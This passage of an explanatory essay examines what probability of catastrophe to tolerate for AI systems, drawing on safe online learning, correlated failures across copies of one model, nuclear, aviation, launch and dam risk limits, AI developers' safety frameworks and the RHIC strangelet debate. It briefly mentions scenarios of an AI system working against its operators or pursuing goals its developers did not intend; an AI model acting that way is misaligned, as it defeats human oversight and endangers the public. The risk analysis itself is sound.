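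In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018) limit a discounted sum of violation probabilities, deliberately and openly ignoring violations in the far future. This allows their controller to always find an acceptable plan, even when disturbances have no maximum size. For an irreversible harm, a fixed horizon of, say, 30 years would be more transparent, because everyone could see when the guarantee ends.

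### Learning while avoiding catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) turn the general compounding formula into an objective for an agent that learns during deployment and has to survive its own mistakes. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, such as an experienced grid operator. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes these payoffs, since in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

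Theories of online learning usually add up payoffs and require only that the average shortfall per round tend to zero. For catastrophic harms, that standard is too weak, because the average risk can fall while the chance of ever having a catastrophe rises. An agent with a 1% risk in each of 10,000 rounds has a survival probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰. If it cuts the risk to 0.1% but runs for a million rounds, the average risk is ten times lower, but the survival probability falls to about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe to tend to zero.

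They first show that, in the worst case, any agent that consults the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never causes one. To prove this, they divide the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and advice about one section reveals nothing about the rest. The number of sections grows faster than the number of questions, so the agent has to guess in most sections. But it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the small risks from wrong guesses add up without limit. If there were as many sections as rounds, each wrong guess would carry so little risk that the survival probability would stay above zero.

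The positive result needs two main assumptions. The mentor's behavior must be learnable by ordinary methods when no catastrophe is possible, and advice for one situation must be nearly as good in a similar one. The agent then mostly follows what it has learned and asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has asked about before. Both the gap and the share of rounds in which it asks for help tend to zero.

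The gap between the agent and its mentor may shrink very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the gap takes about two million times as many rounds, and a power grid has far more than ten. A small gap also means only that the agent does about as well as the mentor, so if human operators would eventually cause a blackout, an agent that matches them will too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI at all where no mentor is almost perfectly safe.

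In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain, which is always safe. He proves that if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot safely explore to find out where acting would help. The grid agent is even worse off because doing nothing is not safe for a grid.

### From one grid to a thousand

The union bound can also be used to divide a total risk among deployments. Suppose a government will accept a 1% chance that at least one region loses its transformers to an AI agent over ten years, and expects 1,000 regions to use one. That makes 10,000 deployment-years, so ε, the violation probability allowed for each agent, is 0.01 / 10,000, or one in a million per year. Aviation regulators divide an accident target among an aircraft's systems in a similar way. If 5,000 regions adopt the agent instead of the expected 1,000 and nobody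 revises ε, the total risk rises to about 5%.

All 1,000 regions might run copies of the same model. The copies share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour, so a situation that causes a fatal error in one copy is likely to cause it in the others. The table compares three cases over one year, with each copy having a 1-in-10,000 chance of a violation. In the middle case, a tenth of that risk comes from a shared flaw that makes every copy fail at once.

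| 1,000 regions, one year | Independent failures | One-tenth shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one region fails | 9.5% | 8.6% | 0.01% |
| Chance that all regions fail | practically zero | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Expected number of failed regions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average number of failed regions if any fail | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1,000 |

Fully correlated failures are about a thousand times rarer and a thousand times larger. A small shared flaw hardly reduces how often failures happen, but it makes a failure of the whole fleet a realistic possibility, which the average of 1.16 regions does not show.

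The expected number of failed regions is the same in all three cases, but the expected harm is not. If one region loses power, its neighbours can send repair crews, and manufacturers can put its orders first. If every region loses power, no neighbour can send help, and factories that already have years-long waiting lists would have to build replacement transformers for all of them, perhaps without power themselves.

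A regulator who counts only the chance of any failure could conclude from the table that, if all the copies are certain to fail together, each can be allowed a 1-in-1,000 chance of a violation per year. The chance of any failure over ten years would still be about 1%, but that failure would mean losing all 1,000 regions. The limit of one in a million per copy prevents this, because the union bound holds whatever the correlation. It still leaves a 1-in-100,000 chance that every region fails within the decade. A regulator who finds that too high needs a separate, lower limit on the chance that the whole fleet fails.

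Taleb and colleagues list monoculture (growing the same crop everywhere) with pandemics and financial crises as cases where a single event can outweigh all the others combined. They say that interdependence increases the probability of ruin. This holds if ruin means the loss of every region, because correlation raises that probability from practically zero to as much as ε. The first row of the table shows the opposite effect because correlation makes the loss of at least one region less likely.

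Copies with the same weights can still fail at different times because conditions differ between regions. A heatwave across a continent, a faulty software update or an attack that works on every copy could cause simultaneous failures. If the trigger reaches regions one at a time, operators may be able to shut down the remaining copies after the first blackout. Using different models offers more protection against a single trigger, but engineers then have to look for each model's own flaws.

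### Developers who each meet the limit

A rule that applies the same ε to every company does not cap the total risk, which grows with the number of companies. Suppose ten companies each keep the probability that their systems cause a global catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 per year. If the risks are independent, the total is about 1% per year and 9.5% over ten years, even though every company complies. The total would be lower if the risks overlap, as they may when companies train on similar data or copy one another's methods, but a regulator who cannot measure the overlap should assume the sum of the individual risks.

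To control the total risk, someone has to set a limit and divide it among companies. If every company got an equal share, a developer could get a larger allowance by splitting into two. Each new competitor would also shrink the existing companies' shares, so they would have to make their systems safer, possibly after deploying them. Shares proportional to use would remove the incentive to split, but they would give the largest allowance to the company whose systems are most widely used.

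A budget also works only if it covers every developer. If nine companies each keep their risk to 1 in 1,000 per year and a tenth, outside the regulator's reach, runs a risk of 1 in 20, the total is about 5.9% per year. Shutting down the other nine would reduce it only to 5%.

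## Risk levels in other industries and what AI has taken from them

Regulators of nuclear reactors, airliners, rockets and dams have had to decide what probability of disaster to tolerate. Their figures range from 1 in 10,000 per year to 1 in a billion per hour. They derived these figures in different ways and applied them to different events and units, though people who write about AI risk often quote them as a ready-made standard. AI developers have adopted the idea of a threshold, but mostly without specifying a probability.

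### How American regulators derived the nuclear goals

In the 1950s and 1960s, American regulators asked reactor designers to guard against a set of hypothetical accidents but did not quantify the remaining risk. Nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

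Earlier, in 1973, regulatory staff had suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Three years later, the regulator's advisory committee proposed a weaker standard with the same figure. The staff had applied the figure to any accident that exceeded certain radiation doses, whereas the committee applied it to accidents about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner.

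After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the committee urged the Commission to adopt quantitative goals, and in 1980 it offered a trial set. It based them partly on a comparison with coal, estimating that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. For the same output, it proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant and a goal of fewer than two. It also wanted to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000 deaths.

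The Commission dropped that weighting. After two workshops, a round of public comment and a two-year trial, it adopted its final policy in 1986. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two figures show whether plants achieve this:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
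- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, so the first limit is about 1 in 2 million per year. The Commission chose 0.1% because it expected that people living or working near a plant would then have no special concern about it. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The Commission therefore set the figure by judging what people would accept, not by calculation.

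Estimates of deaths among a plant's neighbours are very uncertain, so the Commission also wanted figures that depend on the reactor alone. Its 1982 draft limited the probability of a large core melt to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, had proposed the same limit, arguing that an accident like Three Mile Island would then happen about once in several decades across all the expected reactors. The final policy omitted this limit, but in 1990 the Commission endorsed it as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

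The 1986 policy also proposed that the probability of a large release of radioactive material should be below one in a million per reactor-year. Staff spent years trying to define "large". In 1993 they concluded that, under any definition, this limit would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the 0.1% goals, and the Commission let them stop. The advisory committee preferred to combine the core-damage limit with a second limit, that the containment building fail in at most one in ten cases of core damage. Together these limits allow a release about once in 100,000 reactor-years.

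Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares AI with four regulated industries, describes the American figures as levels that operators must demonstrate. But in 1990 the NRC decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and it uses the goals mainly to judge its own regulations. An NRC staff paper also notes that the policy "was not a regulation", though it influenced decisions about whether existing plants needed further safety measures.

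Other countries chose different levels for the same events. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation of safety thresholds, lists a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year for the United States and Japan, and 1 in 100,000 for France, Russia, Finland and Canada. For large releases, the thresholds range from 1 in 100,000 in the United States and Japan to 1 in 10 million in France and Russia.

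### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators could start from accident records. These showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the next two steps. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together became less than one accident in 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and gave each an equal share:

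$$\frac{10^{-7}\text{ per hour}}{100} = 10^{-9}\text{ per hour}$$

The limit of one in a billion is thus each failure condition's share of a total risk budget, divided using the union bound. An aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet the limit for each and still reach three times the total budget. The method also requires engineers to list the failure conditions, which nobody can yet do with confidence for an AI agent that runs a power grid.

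*AC 25.1309-1B*, a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, covers how to calculate the average probability per flight hour. The limit of one in a billion per flight hour corresponds to the term "extremely improbable", which ASTM, a standards organisation, defines as so unlikely that nobody expects the event during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million hours, so a single failure condition at the limit has about a 6% chance of ever causing an accident in that fleet. If all 100 conditions are at the limit, the expected number of accidents is about six.

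### Rockets and dams

American launch rules limit both collective and individual risk. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives the limits as 1 in 10,000 per launch for the public as a whole and one in a million for the most endangered individual. The collective limit applies to the expected number of casualties, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of one casualty counts the same as a one-in-a-million chance of 100. Without the individual limit, a launch company could concentrate the entire 1-in-10,000 risk on one household under the flight path. The limits for people who work on the launch are looser, at 1 in 5,000 collectively and 1 in 100,000 for an individual.

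Both limits apply to each launch, so the yearly risk can grow with the number of launches.

For dams, the US Bureau of Reclamation uses a line on a chart of annual failure probability against number of deaths. The Dutch have a similar line for floods. Where the American line has a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, the tolerated probability is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. For example, if the tolerated probability is 1 in 10,000 per year for a failure that kills 10 people, it is 1 in 1,000,000 per year for one that kills 1,000. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 per year in both cases.

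A CVaR limit on an all-or-nothing harm has the same effect because it also caps expected deaths. The nuclear advisory committee's exponent of 1.2 would have produced a steeper line, with a hundredfold increase in early deaths cutting the tolerated probability by a factor of about 250.

### Britain's bands and ALARP

British nuclear regulators use two thresholds for the annual risk that a plant kills a member of the public (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). A risk above 1 in 10,000 is "unacceptable", and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

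The usual test of ALARP is whether the cost of a further safety measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. A measure that costs $3 million and prevents $2 million worth of harm would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably require it, since a cost 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The ratio that would count as grossly disproportionate is a matter of judgement, and Koessler and colleagues report complaints that the principle is vague, makes people harmfully risk-averse and stifles innovation.

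A plain limit gives no reason to reduce a risk that is already below it, and ALARP corrects this weakness. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the grid agent's risk is 9 in 100,000, its owners satisfy a chance constraint without doing more, even if a cheap change would cut the risk to 1 in 100,000. ALARP would require them to make that change.

American regulators considered a similar duty. In its 1982 draft, the Commission wrote that risks to society should be as low as reasonably achievable, but in the 1983 version it removed those words and told staff not to analyse further improvements at plants that met all the objectives. Behrens and Özcan write that numerical thresholds matter less in Britain, where the regulator judges each plant's safety case individually. The US dam guidelines go further than the British bands and now apply ALARP anywhere on the chart, including where the risk is already below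 the line.

### Why the numbers cannot be compared directly

The table leaves out dams, whose limit is a line rather than a single number.

| Event | Unit | Level | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt death of an average person within a mile of a US reactor | Person-year | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | 1986 |
| Fatal cancer among people within ten miles of a US reactor | Person-year | 0.1% of the risk from all other causes | 1986 |
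| Large release from a US reactor | Reactor-year | 1 in 1 million (proposed guideline) | 1986 |
| Severe core damage at a US reactor | Reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 (benchmark) | 1990 |
| Catastrophic failure condition on a US airliner | Flight hour, for each condition | 1 in 1 billion | 1988 |
| Casualties among the public from a US launch | Launch | 1 in 10,000 (expected number) | 2020 |
| Most endangered member of the public at a US launch | Launch | 1 in 1 million | 2020 |
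| Death of a member of the public from a British nuclear plant | Year | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | 2020 |

The aviation limit is 1 in a billion per flight hour for each failure condition, and the limit on core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The aviation figure is 100,000 times smaller, but it covers an hour rather than a year and only one failure condition. If an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year, one failure condition at the limit has a probability of 3 in a million per year, and 100 of them together have a probability of about 3 in 10,000, three times the core-damage limit. The events also differ in severity, since a crash may kill everyone on board, while core damage may kill nobody if the containment holds.

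*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts a limit of one catastrophic event per billion flight hours into one per 114,155 plane-years. This assumes that the aircraft flies continuously, and it treats the limit for one failure condition as the limit for all catastrophic accidents. With 100 conditions, each at the limit, the same aircraft would have an average of one accident per 1,142 years.

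The difference matters for an AI agent because it runs every hour of the year. If the grid agent met aviation's objective for all systems, one accident in 10 million hours, its annual probability of a violation would be about 1 in 1,142. With independent agents in 1,000 regions, the chance of at least one months-long blackout in the first year would be 58%, so the risk level that people accept for airliners would be far too high here.

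### How much the comparison supports

The argument for borrowing these levels is consistency. A death from an AI failure is no less bad than a death from a reactor accident, so people have no obvious reason to accept a higher risk of it. Koessler and colleagues add that setting the same threshold for different risks helps allocate safety resources consistently. Campos and colleagues argue that developers should have to justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries. In its conclusion, *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* objects that many people are comfortable with probabilities of human extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives.

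Consistency with other industries does not determine which standard to borrow, because the same ε can meet one and fail another. Suppose a months-long blackout would kill 1% of a region's five million people, and ε is 1 in 10,000 per year. Each resident's risk of death is then one in a million per year, at the edge of what British regulators call broadly acceptable. But the blackout would kill 50,000 people at once. The dam line in the earlier example would allow such an event only once in 50 million years, so this ε is 5,000 times too high by that standard. The American nuclear figures resemble the British test of individual risk. In 1985 the advisory committee reviewed the cancer goal and pointed out that it took no account of how many people an accident affected.

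Critics of the analogy point to the evidence behind the older standards. Aviation had records of millions of flight hours. Nuclear engineers had few accidents to study, but they could estimate the risk of a whole plant from the failure rates of its components. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five industries and finds that all of them supplement probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet in specified situations, however unlikely those situations are. It argues that it is hard to guarantee that an AI system will meet such requirements, because its developers cannot fully explain the internal workings that training produces.

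Even for reactors, risk estimates can depend heavily on how they are calculated. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The original calculations put an accident at Watts Bar at about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah, and a recalculation reduced that to twice as likely. If a change in the analysis can shift the result by a factor of six, an estimate slightly below 1 in 10,000 is weak evidence that a plant meets the goal.

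These objections concern whether anyone can show that the true probability p is below ε. They give no reason to choose a higher ε for AI. A developer who cannot estimate a system's risk will find it harder than a reactor operator to show that p is below ε, but it would be odd to loosen the limit for that reason.

The older levels also exclude some hazards, which is a more damaging problem. The Commission left sabotage out of its safety goals in 1983 because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and promised to keep that risk very low by other means. The American structural standard in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* similarly excludes earthquakes, tsunamis and extraordinary events from its reliability targets. Many of the worst AI scenarios involve someone who misuses a system or a system that works against its operators. The nuclear goals were never meant to cover deliberate acts, so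 a level taken from them is little guide to how much of that risk is tolerable.

The older standards also assume the damage is limited. After a reactor accident, the rest of the country still functions, and regulators can apply what they learn to other reactors. A worldwide AI catastrophe would make it harder to keep functioning and to apply the lessons, which is a reason to set ε lower than the nuclear figures.

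Benefits may justify a higher tolerated probability. The nuclear goals compare reactors with other sources of the same electricity, and the advisory committee based its proposed ceiling directly on deaths caused by coal. An AI system's owners could argue for a higher level if it offers much larger benefits than its alternatives, but they would first have to say what the benefits are and who receives them. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject a popular point of comparison, average human performance, as a standard for safety-critical AI because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people.

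Several of these figures are regulators' design goals, and actual performance can be worse. Cores have melted in five reactors (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) within roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, although most of those reactors never had to meet the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000. Anyone who argues that society already tolerates 1 in 10,000 should specify whether they mean the design goal or the observed rate.

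### Risk thresholds as a basis for capability thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They could choose how to express the thresholds. Most developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safety measures. One example is the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon.

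Koessler and colleagues argue that a capability threshold should be based on a risk threshold. A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm, for example by requiring that a model raise the chance of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by no more than a stated number of percentage points. In their procedure, a company or regulator first sets the risk threshold. Analysts then map the ways a model could cause the harm and find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold unless the company adds safeguards.

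Suppose, for example, that ε is 1 in 10,000 per year for an AI-assisted attack that destroys a region's transformers. Suppose also that 20 groups would attempt such an attack each year, and that a model with a certain level of hacking skill would give each an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of success. The added risk is about 20 in 10,000 per year, so that level of skill is above the capability threshold. Safeguards that stop 95% of the attempts would bring the risk down to ε.

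The calculation depends on the estimates of 20 groups and 1 in 10,000, and Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates highly unreliable. They therefore want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and to use risk thresholds to help decide where to set them. They also expect that companies required to stay below a risk threshold will have an incentive to produce low estimates. They expect the threshold itself to be hard to set, because whoever sets it has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much to count the cost of safety measures, and allow for uncertainty about all of these.

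They argue for stating a number anyway because it stops a company from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the results. It also leaves the company free to find new safety measures, whereas a fixed list might lock in poor ones. A capability threshold without a probability can be too strict as well as too loose, since a dangerous ability may cause little harm if attackers have no access to the model.

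Campos and colleagues go further and want tolerances expressed as probability multiplied by severity. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a described scenario with a probability attached. They then link the tolerance to measures of how dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards work. Fixing any two of these three quantities determines the third, as in the example, where ε and the level of hacking skill determined that the safeguards had to stop 95% of the attempts.

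Campos and colleagues illustrate the format with a limit of 10% per year on the chance that someone damages critical infrastructure with a language model's help. At that rate, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is about 65%. Such damage can be much less serious than the loss of a region's transformers, but for a catastrophe, the same limit would be a thousand times the American benchmark for reactor core damage.

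Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) took a more qualitative approach in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety for errors in the estimates, and comparing risks with suitable base cases to decide whether an increase is minimal or substantial. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, before harm has occurred. But they deliberately draw no red lines and give no definitive probabilities, so a company could follow much of their advice without choosing a value for ε.

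### What developers state

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No developer expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented a process for setting it. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. The scores cover only what companies published, so a company could have had an unpublished internal figure.

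Some developers state a severity. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. These figures define the violation but do not set ε, so a company could use either definition while accepting a one-in-a-million or a one-in-ten chance of the harm. Google DeepMind's framework explicitly attaches no risk acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

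Regulators have not set a tolerated probability either. The EU's AI Act calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of risks but does not specify an acceptable level. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million if a company violates its own. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, since a commitment merely to avoid "unacceptable" risk is hard to violate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still describes capability thresholds as the most common way to decide which risks are acceptable. It criticizes these thresholds because they capture whether a harm is possible but often neglect the circumstances that determine how likely it is.

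Many developers also judge marginal risk, which is how much a model changes risk compared with a baseline such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's product. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each step looks small while the total risk grows unnoticed. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the most dangerous one available, the risk after 25 such steps could reach about 11 times the original.

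A fixed baseline avoids this, and so does a rule that allows no increase. European transport regulators have such a rule, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The rule can keep the risk per system steady or reduce it as new systems are introduced, but it does not limit the total risk if the number of systems grows.

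### Who should choose the level

In the four industries that Behrens and Özcan examined (nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals), government agencies usually define the acceptable level of risk, and companies have to show that they meet it. AI companies mostly set their own rules. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to define risk thresholds, and Campos and colleagues want regulators to do so through democratic processes. Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare them with a tolerance fixed in advance.

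The main reason to keep developers out of the choice is that they receive much of the benefit while other people bear most of the harm. But public processes are slow. The American nuclear goals took seven years from the committee's first recommendation to the final policy, and staff were still working out how to apply them seven years after that. Regulation has also tended to come only after disasters, which is too late when the harm is irreversible. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the Teton Dam collapse in 1976.

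Developers accept some risk every time they release a model, whether or not they state a figure. Campos and colleagues therefore want them to publish a risk tolerance until regulators act, and to consult the public when they set it. An interim figure would at least give other people something to dispute. But it could also become the starting point for later rules, as the nuclear industry's arguments may have done for reactors, so regulators should not treat it as evidence of what society accepts.

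Khlaaf and Myers West see a greater danger in leaving the choice to the industry. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of using a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify weaker safety standards, especially for military uses. They argue that Cold War engineers also faced an arms race, yet developed strict limits for nuclear systems. They rely on Chauncey Starr, an engineer and a founder of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy the role of technical experts ends once they have quantified the risk.

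The frameworks contain some evidence for this charge. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let the companies judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic's version stated that if another developer had dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic would add little risk and might lower its own requirements. This reasoning can be correct for one company, since a reckless competitor may pose a far larger risk. But when every company reasons this way, they all end up following the standard of the least careful one.

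However, the nuclear limits owe less to broad democratic deliberation than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Their example is Starr's proposal for nuclear power, which set an upper bound of one death per 10,000 people per year and a design target of one per 100 million. According to the NRC history, Starr made the proposal at the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, and wanted to rely heavily on the owners' financial interest in protecting their plants. The Commission adopted neither number. It heard from industry, public interest groups and universities before choosing its own, and its staff then tested the trial goals against past regulatory decisions.

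## Scaling tolerated risk to harms that affect everyone

The limits for reactors, airliners and dams apply to accidents that leave most of the world unharmed. One way to adapt them is to lower ε in inverse proportion to the number of deaths. If a dam line allows a failure that kills 10 people once in 10,000 years, extending it to eight billion deaths would allow one such event in 8 trillion years. Nobody drew that line with extinction in mind, and simple proportion may not be the right rule when there would be no survivors. Physicists have faced this question with real experiments, first with the atomic bomb and later with a particle collider.

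### Compton's three in a million

Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of this was more than about three in a million. According to Buck, the calculated chance turned out to be slightly lower. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* equates Compton's limit with about 7,000 expected deaths, since about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945.

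No known calculation produced such a figure. In a report on the question, scientists at Los Alamos, where the bomb was built, argued from established physics that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to sustain itself. The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the report contained no probability and nothing from which to derive one. The scientists did allow that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than their analysis covered. Hans Bethe, who had led the bomb project's theoretical division, called ignition "simply impossible" in 1976. In 2000 he told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

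Compton lived for three years after Buck's article and never disputed it, so he probably did say something like it. If so, the number is worthless as an estimate of p, but it is some evidence about ε because it indicates what risk to everyone a senior scientist would accept in wartime. Buck also reported that Compton said Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity. Germany surrendered two months before the test, which removed much of the reason for accepting even a small risk.

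### The collider debate

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A comment by the physicist Frank Wilczek in *Scientific American* set off public alarm about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many "strange" quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, and might grow until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek had called such a disaster "not plausible". According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

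The reviewers relied mainly on theory. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues give several reasons why a dangerous strangelet should not exist and why a collider could not make one if it did. One model fitted to earlier experiments implied about one strangelet of a representative size in 10⁴³ collisions, and another implied one in 2 × 10²⁷. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁵. But RHIC would produce only 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the danger is negligible if either model is right.

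They also wanted evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Some are heavy nuclei that hit other heavy nuclei much as the gold nuclei would at RHIC.

*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) identified a possible gap in this argument. A strangelet made on the Moon might move so fast that it would break up before coming to rest, whereas one made in RHIC's head-on collisions could be nearly stationary. The paper instead considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would notice the extra explosions. The paper concluded from the observed rate of supernovae that each RHIC collision had less than a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of making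 a dangerous strangelet. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the chance of destroying the Earth is at most 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years.

Dar and colleagues added that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". However, if the probability per collision is exactly at their bound, the expected number of dangerous strangelets over that time is

$$(2 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{-19} \times (5 \times 10^{8}) = 1$$

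By the compounding formula, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%, so their bound cannot rule out that a 500-million-year run would probably destroy the Earth. The same mistake affects their more pessimistic case, in which strangelets consume stars slowly and the "safe" period is five million years.

The first version of the Brookhaven review had a similar problem. It described the supernova bound as a factor of 10⁸ below the value "required for the safety of RHIC", but that value corresponds to one dangerous strangelet during the collider's lifetime. It also said that calculations based on the Moon's survival left a "comfortable margin of error", although on cautious assumptions they allowed a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of destroying the Earth.

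Kent later guessed at how this happened. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Its survival therefore seems to settle the matter. But if RHIC has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of making one, the expected number on the Moon falls to one. The Moon then had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

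After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions. Refined calculations put their bounds between 2 in 100 billion and 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions, and they said they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. They also conceded that the bounds would fail if strangelets had certain unlucky properties, several of which Kent had discussed in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Kent's understanding is that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

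These figures are upper bounds on p, which could be far lower or zero, so they don't show that RHIC was dangerous. Kent objects that people presented the bounds as sufficient reassurance without an agreed ε to compare them with. Kent proposes testing a bound offered on its own by asking whether we would go ahead if we knew that the true probability equaled the bound.

### Three derivations of a limit

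Kent's first limit comes from expected deaths. With six billion people alive, a catastrophe of probability p causes an expected 6 × 10⁹ × p deaths. An experiment that was certain to kill one person would not have a negligible effect on safety, so a negligible risk of killing everyone must satisfy

$$p \ll \frac{1}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-10}$$

This limit applies to the whole experiment, not to each year. It assumes that only people alive now count and that a small chance of many deaths is at least as bad as the expected number of deaths happening for certain. The supernova bound of 2 in 100 million does not meet the limit, since it allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest of the revised lunar bounds allows 60,000. Kent doubts that anyone would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

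Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN team behind the supernova bound, reportedly called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. A person can reasonably refuse to let tiny probabilities of enormous harms dominate a decision, but then needs another way to compare a small chance of killing everyone with a larger chance of killing a few, and that method must still account for the size of the harm.

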